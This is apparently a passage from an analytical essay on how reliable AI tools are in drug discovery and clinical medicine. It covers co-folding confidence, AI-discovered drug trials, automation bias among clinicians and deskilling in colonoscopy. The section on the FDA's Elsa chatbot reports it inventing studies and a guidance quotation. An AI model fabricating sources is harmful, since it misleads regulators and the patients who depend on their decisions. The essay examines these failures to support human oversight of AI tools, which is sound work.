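A wrong structure is hard to spot because it looks as tidy on the screen as a correct one. Co-folding models attach a confidence score to each prediction, and users rely on it to warn them of errors. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, checked the scores of seven models that each made 25 predictions per case. In about three-quarters of the cases, all 25 were right or all 25 were wrong, so it made no difference which one the user chose. In the remaining cases, the most confident prediction was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random.

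Confidence was more useful for deciding whether to trust a case at all, with an average AUC of 0.76. Zhang and colleagues found something similar for GPCRs. Confidence was consistently lower when the model had put the compound in the wrong pocket. When confidence was very high, the predicted position was correct in more than 75% of cases, though a chemist who trusted only these predictions would still be wrong up to a quarter of the time.

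Broster and colleagues found a better warning sign in the amount of agreement among the 25 predictions. For each prediction they take the distance *d* to each of its three nearest neighbours, count anything above 2 ångströms as 2, and calculate

agreement score = 1 − average of (*d* ÷ 2).

The score is 0.9 if every prediction has three neighbours 0.2 ångströms away, and zero if no prediction has a neighbour within 2 ångströms. It had an average AUC of 0.87 and needs no extra training or experiments.

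Agreement among a model's predictions can still mislead, since a model that has memorised the wrong answer may repeat it 25 times. When all 25 predictions fell into one tight group, 93% of them were correct and 7% were wrong. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the best confidence threshold ranged from 0.75 for one model to 0.99 for another, so a team that loses access to its model and switches to another needs a new threshold.

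### Results in patients

It is hard to judge an AI tool from a failed trial, as the best-known clinical disappointments show. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 was an eczema cream designed to block receptors that the company's software had linked to both itching and inflammation. In April 2023 the company reported that the cream was safe in a phase 2a trial but had not relieved itching or inflammation. The receptors may have been the wrong target, or the cream may not have blocked them well enough.

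In May 2025, Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug candidate for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of leaky blood vessels in the brain. The company's founders had found the compound by using software to compare microscope images of cells. In a trial of 62 patients, scans suggested that lesions were smaller after a year on the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm this. The failure counts against the idea that making diseased cells look healthy in a dish will help patients. It is not evidence about AI's ability to design molecules, because chemists had known the compound for decades.

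Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the strongest case for AI in drug development, because AI helped choose its target and design the molecule. Its phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and steadily reduces how much air they can hold. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less.

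A difference of 118 ml would matter to patients, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 ml for placebo. Combining them gives a range of about −10 to 250 ml for the difference, so chance could explain it. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and only a larger, longer trial can show whether the drug works.

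The best available estimate of success rates for AI-discovered drugs comes from a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, the first real test of benefit, four succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

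If the pattern holds, AI is helping companies to make safe molecules with good drug-like properties, but not yet to choose better targets. Companies may also have started with well-understood targets, which would raise the phase 1 figure without any help from AI.

By February 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug, and Isomorphic Labs had not begun its first clinical trial. Takeda had reported successful phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, in December 2025, but the pill counts as an AI drug only under a broad definition because its discoverers relied heavily on physics-based simulation.

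### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

AI tools can also mislead regulators. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a chatbot meant to speed up tasks such as reviewing trial plans and choosing factories to inspect. Within weeks, CNN reported that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. In NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software*, one reviewer described a similar problem with FDA guidance, the documents that tell companies what the agency expects. Elsa had produced a quotation so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cited guidance.

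A health department spokesperson replied that anyone familiar with language models knows they "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. The spokesperson also said that Elsa had made many tasks more efficient. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that most staff used Elsa to organise work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. That is only partly reassuring, because Elsa had reportedly invented studies when used to find them.

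These accounts come from a few staff members, most of them anonymous, and NOTUS does not report that an invented study influenced a decision on a drug. They also describe the first version of Elsa, which had no access to the agency's own files. That may have made fabrication more likely, because a language model asked about a document it cannot open may make up a plausible answer.

The FDA later released Elsa 4.0, which can search the web through a secured service, analyse data and generate documents. It has also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform and begun connecting Elsa to it. Staff used to upload documents into each chat, but they will increasingly be able to ask Elsa about the whole collection.

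Better access should reduce invented references, but it may not reduce omissions, which are as hard to spot here as in an AI scribe's notes. For example, a summary of a 10,000-page application could leave out three cases of liver damage.

The FDA has also replaced the model behind Elsa, which was originally Anthropic's Claude. The announcement of version 4.0 states that Elsa runs in a Google Cloud environment but does not name the new model, which may make different mistakes from the old one. The FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output, but the announcement gives no error rate from before or after the change.

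### What experiments catch

Laboratory tests catch most false positives cheaply. In the hypothetical screen, 476 of the 500 tests on the familiar target and 495 on the unfamiliar one give negative results. The company pays for those tests, but no patient is at risk. A wrongly predicted structure is a more expensive mistake, because chemists may spend months altering the wrong part of a molecule before the results make them suspicious. If the laboratory can obtain an experimental structure, it can check the prediction against it.

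Physics-based docking software can catch some wrong structures earlier. Zhang and colleagues looked at 84 GPCR cases in which Boltz found the right pocket but placed the compound wrongly in it. In 45 of them, docking programs produced a correct position among their top five suggestions, though the user still has to pick the right one. Most of Zhang's team work for Schrödinger, which sells the programs.

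Researchers chose among the predicted positions of a compound in the protein's pocket by using a slower calculation of how small changes to the compound should alter its binding, then comparing the results with laboratory measurements. This check can also accept a wrong prediction. In one case, a compound predicted to sit upside down in the pocket still passed because the variants that chemists had made differed only in its symmetrical middle. The check works only when chemists have already made and measured a varied set of related compounds, so it is least available for new targets.

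Animal studies catch many toxic compounds that a model has classified as safe, but they take months and kill animals. They are less useful for predicting whether a drug will help, since a mouse with an artificially induced disease may respond when patients do not. Often only a phase 2 trial can show that the target was wrong. By then the company has spent years on the drug, and patients have taken something that did not help them. Even a large trial can miss a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000.

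### Compounds that nobody tests

Szalay's reassurance that experiments can confirm AI's predictions applies only to compounds that somebody tests. When a model wrongly rejects a good compound, nobody tests it, so nobody learns of the mistake.

In the screen on the familiar target, the model rejects 989,510 compounds, of which 500, or about one in 2,000, are active. If the company tested 500 of the rejected compounds as a check, it would probably find no active ones and might conclude that the model had missed none, although it had missed half of all the active compounds.

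This often does no harm, because a project needs only a few good starting points, and the other 500 active compounds may be no better than the ones it has. The loss is serious when the model consistently rejects the same kind of compound. AlphaFold 3 missed all 20 cases in which a loop of Mac1 opened to make room for a compound. The Boltz model often placed compounds in a GPCR's main pocket when they actually bind at less usual sites. A team relying on such predictions would tend to discard compounds that work in a new way, which are often the ones it most wants.

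The strongest compounds are at particular risk of being missed. The kinase study found that Boltz-2 underestimates the strength of strong binders and overestimates that of weak ones. Suppose a compound binds 100 times as tightly as the average, but the model predicts only ten times. A team that keeps only compounds predicted to bind more than 30 times as tightly as the average will discard it. Taking the 500 highest-ranked compounds instead would avoid much of this problem, because the model ranked compounds better than it estimated their strength.

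Toxicity models can lead a company to discard good compounds later in development, when it has spent more on each one. If a model wrongly flags 20% of safe compounds, a company with 50 safe candidates will drop about ten of them. The company is unlikely to run animal studies on compounds it believes are toxic, so it won't find out which of the rejected ones were safe.

Companies can estimate these losses by testing some compounds with mediocre and poor docking scores, even though such tests look wasteful. Chemists made and tested compounds like these in the three real screens. The results show how quickly the share of active compounds falls as the score gets worse, and so roughly how many active compounds lie below the cut-off. The tests work best just below the cut-off, where active compounds are still common enough to find.

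A second method can also recover compounds that the first one rejected, if the two make different mistakes. In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold 3's errors correlated more strongly with those of Chai-1, another co-folding model (0.72), than with those of docking (0.45), so adding docking to AlphaFold 3 would probably recover more compounds than adding Chai-1. If the whole industry screened with similar models trained on the same public structures, many companies would reject the same good compounds, and no competitor's success would reveal the mistake.

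## Why human checkers miss AI errors

Laboratory tests eventually expose most of the bad compounds that a model recommends. In a hospital, the only check on an AI tool's answer is often a person looking at the same scan or record. The argument from human oversight assumes first that the expert notices when the tool has failed, and here that has to be true for every patient. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice, and many followed it.

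### Reasonable trust and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes two common forms. In an error of commission, a clinician drops a correct judgement because the tool disagrees. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because the tool raised no alert.

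Following a tool that is usually right can be sensible even when one disagrees with it. Suppose a tool and a doctor each classify scans as showing a tumour or not. The tool is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 scans they disagree on about 26, and the tool is right on 18 of those. A doctor who knows nothing else about a disputed scan should go with the tool.

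Suppose she sees a sign she knows well, and her judgement is right on 98% of scans with that sign. In 1,000 such scans, she and the tool disagree on about 116, and she is right on 98 of those. If she still goes with the tool, that is automation bias, because she has set aside strong evidence.

Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice can't easily separate the two cases, because a doctor who believes a tool is almost always right may be acting sensibly when she follows it. This makes little difference to the first premise, since the error reaches the patient either way.

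### Wrong advice about images

In the best-known experiment, run in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists saw a rating next to each image that they believed came from a new AI product. Dratsch's team made this rating correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

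Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating for 79.7% of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results don't apply directly to a screening clinic, because the study used no real AI tool, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and no patient was waiting for a result. Both percentages in each pair also come from radiologists who saw a suggestion, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

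A missing prompt can mislead readers too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Taib and colleagues (2026), who tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong.

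Inaccurate advice may mislead people whether or not they believe it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse under either label.

In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested systematically biased models, which repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and that pictures explaining the model's reasoning did not remove the effect. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

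### Wrong advice from language models

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

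The doctors whose ChatGPT advice was unchanged averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the harm came from the three cases with altered advice, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

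In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that an AI tool made by itself. The tool, CORA, answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

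What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on the citations:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was mostly reasonable. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when at least two of three physicians saw support in a citation, and on 65.8% when fewer did. The harm came from the few cases in which a source seemed to support a wrong answer. But the bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves decided which citations were supportive. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

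It is less clear how often doctors copy AI advice in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of doctors without PreA, which the researchers took as evidence against direct copying. But if PreA's assessments were mostly right, the notes would look alike whether or not doctors copied from PreA. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when PreA was wrong.

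### Why the errors get through

A clinician who sees an AI tool's answer first may find it harder to form an independent one. Orson Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, with one that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

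Errors are also rare enough that most checks find nothing wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI tool. The tool showed a wrong answer in 120 of 5,264 readings, or one in 44. If an independent check took five minutes, a pathologist would spend almost four hours on checks for each wrong answer, and after 43 correct answers she would have little reason to suspect the next one.

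In 93 of those 120 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the tool's wrong answer. The pathologist had dropped a correct diagnosis in only 12 of the 93, so automation bias was less severe than the total suggests. In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. Some samples are hard for both pathologists and the tool. Pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 68% of the readings where the tool was wrong, but in at most 18% of all readings. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 0.4% of readings. The actual figure was at least 1.5%, so the human check offered much less protection than the two separate error rates suggest.

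The 12 dropped diagnoses also matter. At most 39 of the 120 pathologists' unaided diagnoses could have been correct, so the tool's wrong answer led pathologists to drop about a third or more of the correct ones.

Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors wrote that clinicians' usual time pressures would probably compound errors from automation bias. The effort needed to check AI output also varies with the task. Sánchez notes that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He suggests this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

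As with AI scribes, omissions are especially hard to find. Greengrass gives the example of software that summarises a patient's case at shift handover. The summary may keep the leading diagnosis but leave out the doubts about it and the result that should have made the team reconsider. To find what is missing, the next doctor would have to read the whole record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A clinician at NYU Langone, a New York health system that has tested AI-drafted notes, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that busy people easily copy and paste without considering what one or two wrong sentences may lead to later.

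FDA reviewers who ask Elsa to summarise an application face the same difficulty. The experiments by Dratsch, Qazi, Chanda and their colleagues tested clinicians, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers and laboratory scientists. A chemist may discover a mistake later through her experiments, but a reviewer who doesn't notice that a summary left something out may not learn of it until patients are taking the drug.

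### Experience, training and explanations

Experience seems to help, but not reliably. In the Dratsch experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In Xu's study, primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians often abandoned correct answers, although 20 of the 46 had at least ten years of experience after specialist training.

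Experienced clinicians may also check AI output differently from junior ones. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use a tool that shows how a patient's risk has changed and which factors drive the prediction. The senior clinicians examined the underlying data more and tried to find fault with the tool's reasoning, while the junior ones mainly used the tool to organise their own analysis. Overall, using the tool raised clinicians' confidence but left their accuracy about the same.

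It is still unknown whether training helps. All of Qazi's participants had taken the 20-hour course, and planted errors still misled them. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. But hospitals can't assume that staff who have taken such a course will catch errors.

Explanations can improve average accuracy without helping people recognise a wrong answer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with a tool's predictions alone and 82.7% when the tool also explained them, though 20 did worse. In Xu's study, explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. In the Jabbour experiment, explanations brought no statistically significant improvement when the model was biased.

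Greengrass contrasts simple clinical scores, whose rules anyone can inspect, with opaque models, whose explanations are a second output that may not describe how the model reached the first. A doctor who checks a diagnosis against such an explanation is still relying on the tool that made the diagnosis.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, but the trial shows that doctors can gain little even when a better answer is available. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians had prompted the model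 badly or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this.

*AI Consilium* describes two later trials with more favourable results. In a 2025 trial, GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, though the physicians took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

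The two opposite errors can occur in the same study. In the 171 cases where Chanda's physicians were wrong and CORA was right, the physicians kept their wrong answer 61 times. Based on the published counts, pathologists in the lung pathology trial ended with a wrong diagnosis in about 366 readings for which the tool had shown the right one, 30 times the number of correct diagnoses they dropped for a wrong answer. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling its staff to be more sceptical of AI could easily do more harm than good.

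Some of this resistance comes from a general distrust of algorithms. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the question found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

Doctors can also ignore advice by never opening the tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested a tool called SHAKED in an emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the study covered 1,138 patients in two units, one with the tool and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet the share of doctors using SHAKED fell from 68% to 30%.

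Each additional hour on shift also cut the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Yesil blames fatigue for the overall decline, but fatigue within a shift doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, unless the shifts got longer. Doctors may also have learned when the tool was worth opening, since they were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so there is no sign that the low use harmed anyone or that more use would have sped up care.

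Given this result, the usual worry that tired doctors rely too much on AI may apply to some tools more than others. Near the end of a shift, a doctor may skip a tool that takes effort to open but accept an answer that is already on the screen.

### Remedies at the moment of checking

A hospital could require doctors to record their own opinion before they see the tool's. Xu's finding about order supports this, but Chanda's physicians all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Judging first therefore probably reduces deference without removing it. It also takes time, and it doesn't suit an AI scribe, because a doctor who had already written her own note wouldn't need the draft.

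The doctor should also keep her opinion from the tool if she wants an independent check. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested language models on 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's reasoning. At least three of the model's possible diagnoses matched the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations without her reasoning and 93.5% with it. Misleading reasoning made 14 of 21 model versions significantly less accurate. A doctor who gives the tool a mistaken diagnosis may therefore take its agreement as independent confirmation.

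**Showing uncertainty.** The most direct evidence for any remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of three other language models' judgements. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

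The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so the benefit could come from either. The lights also gave the physicians new information, because three other models had in effect checked the answer for them. This works well for planted errors that other models can detect. But if all the models make the same mistake, as models with similar training data may, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer.

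A tool can withhold answers that are likely to be wrong instead of showing its uncertainty. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. They were right 62% of the time without AI, and significantly less often when shown wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase in untreated patients appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI, so it may be possible to teach people what a withheld answer means.

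**Planting known errors.** A hospital could also slip known errors into a tool's output, record who catches them, and correct the rest before they affect care. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians override a tool, but he points out that a rate near zero could mean they accept everything or the tool is accurate. Planted errors would help distinguish between the two. The Dratsch and Qazi experiments show that planted errors can measure how well people check. They did not test whether regular planting makes people check better, so the case for it as a remedy is weaker than for the traffic lights.

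Planting errors could in theory help by making errors less rare. If the pathologists' hospital planted one error for every real one, the pathologists would see a wrong answer about every 22 readings instead of every 44. But a hospital would need to plant many errors to estimate how often any one person catches them. A radiologist who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate from 27% to 73%. If a whole department caught 100 of 200, the range for the department's overall rate would be narrower, about 43% to 57%. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and include some on scans that radiologists tend to misread on their own.

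## Whether clinicians and scientists keep the skill to work unaided

The second premise of the argument from human oversight is that a radiologist who notices that a tool is wrong can read the scan herself. Bainbridge doubted in 1983 that plant operators could take over in the same way, but the first direct evidence on doctors dates from 2025.

### Three ways to lack a skill

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of unaided practice. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill in training because the tool did the work from the start. Mis-skilling means learning the tool's errors. For example, a trainee pathologist whose tool regularly labels one rare tumour benign may come to see it as benign too, and still do so after the hospital replaces the tool. Greengrass relates all three to "illness scripts", the mental summaries doctors build of how a disease arises and what it looks like,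 which can fade, fail to form, or form wrongly.

Each of the three needs different evidence. To show deskilling, researchers have to test the same people unaided before and after a period of AI use. They also have to test colleagues who worked without AI over the same months, because a change in patients could otherwise look like lost skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible, since earlier assessments showed that the person was competent. A trainee who never learned the skill has no such assessment, so researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without the tool.

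Mis-skilling is the hardest to detect, because people can score well overall despite it. Researchers would have to test people without the tool on the kinds of cases it gets wrong, and check whether former users make the tool's mistakes more often than people who haven't used it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy suits this research because doctors perform it thousands of times and agree on how to score it. An endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI tools highlight suspected growths on the live video.

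Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

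Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was 25.3% in examinations with AI.

In the months after the tool arrived, doctors did 2.9 points better with AI than without it, but 3.1 points worse than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues therefore asked whether earlier trials had overstated the benefit of AI because using it had weakened the same doctors' unaided work. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. She finds the idea hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had already used AI.

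The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which could also explain the 25.3% detection rate with AI. AI usually raises detection or leaves it unchanged, so it would not normally cause doctors at these centres to find fewer adenomas than they had recently found without it.

The recorded differences between the patients don't support this. The later group had more men (45%, up from 38%), and men have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower after AI was introduced in the raw data, and 31% lower after statistical adjustment.

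But Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The periods before and after the tool was introduced fell in different seasons, and patients were not randomly assigned to them. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because doctors find less when they hurry.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds an objection from letters to the journal. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. The overall adenoma count is weak support for this objection, because it fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, and the result only just missed statistical significance. The count of advanced adenomas is stronger support, because it hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063). If the doctors did miss more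 growths, these were probably the less dangerous ones.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so a change in attention seems more likely. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's highlight may search less widely on days without it. The effect on patients would be the same either way, but a doctor could probably unlearn a habit faster than relearn a skill.

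### Two studies that found no loss

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, and tracked adenoma detection with a CUSUM chart, a running count that a hospital could also use to monitor a sepsis alert.

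Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived improved faster even in the rooms without it, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre, that none of the doctors were beginners, and that the research team included developers of the tool. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but that description seems inaccurate because those doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

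Both studies could be right. Detection may dip in the first months, while doctors get used to having AI in some rooms or on some days but not others, and then recover. The Polish study would catch that dip, but a three-year trend might barely show it. Doctors also tend to improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss. Neither study followed colleagues who never used AI, so neither can separate these effects.

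A Norwegian trial has since tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 endoscopists perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

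| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also detected no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for their unaided skill to decline.

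The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret because its members were still learning. On average, 17 months passed between their first and third phases, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the third phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once AI is removed. They tested doctors after the tool had gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Such a recovery would help a hospital whose supplier withdraws a tool permanently. It would help less in a sudden outage because the staff, like the Polish doctors, would have been using the tool until very recently.

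Sánchez appraised nine studies and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one, the Polish study. He did not include the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Neither found a loss of skill, so adding them weakens the case for deskilling. All three studies concern the same visual task, and none randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. They provide little information about diagnosis from a patient's history, where a chatbot can take over much more of the reasoning. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

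### Trainees who learn with AI

The best clinical evidence on never-skilling suggests that training with AI does not stop doctors from learning to work unaided. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. Each trainee first had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

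The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors had learned to look carefully from the tool's frequent alerts.

The published confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look more certain than it is. It is based on 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and detection rates vary a great deal between doctors regardless of how they trained. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had had higher detection rates than all three of the others, there would be a 1 in 20 probability of that happening by chance.

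The study also provides slight evidence about mis-skilling. The AI-trained doctors found ten of the smaller growths of a flat kind that is easy to miss, and the others found three. A trainee who had learned to rely on highlights might have overlooked these growths. The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that the trainees had picked up a blind spot.

Experiments on students and programmers are less encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several of them. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. The students did better during practice, but when they later worked alone, they did worse than students who had never had AI. A version that guided students through problems avoided most of this harm. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI access learned less about an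 unfamiliar software library.

These experiments differ from colonoscopy in what the AI left for the learner to do. The colonoscopy tool pointed out a spot, but the trainee still had to steer the camera, examine the growth and decide whether to remove it. An unrestricted chatbot can do the whole exercise, so a medical student who asks it for the diagnosis before forming her own is closer to the mathematics students than to the endoscopists. No one has yet shown that this stops her from learning to diagnose, and Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

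### When the help disappears

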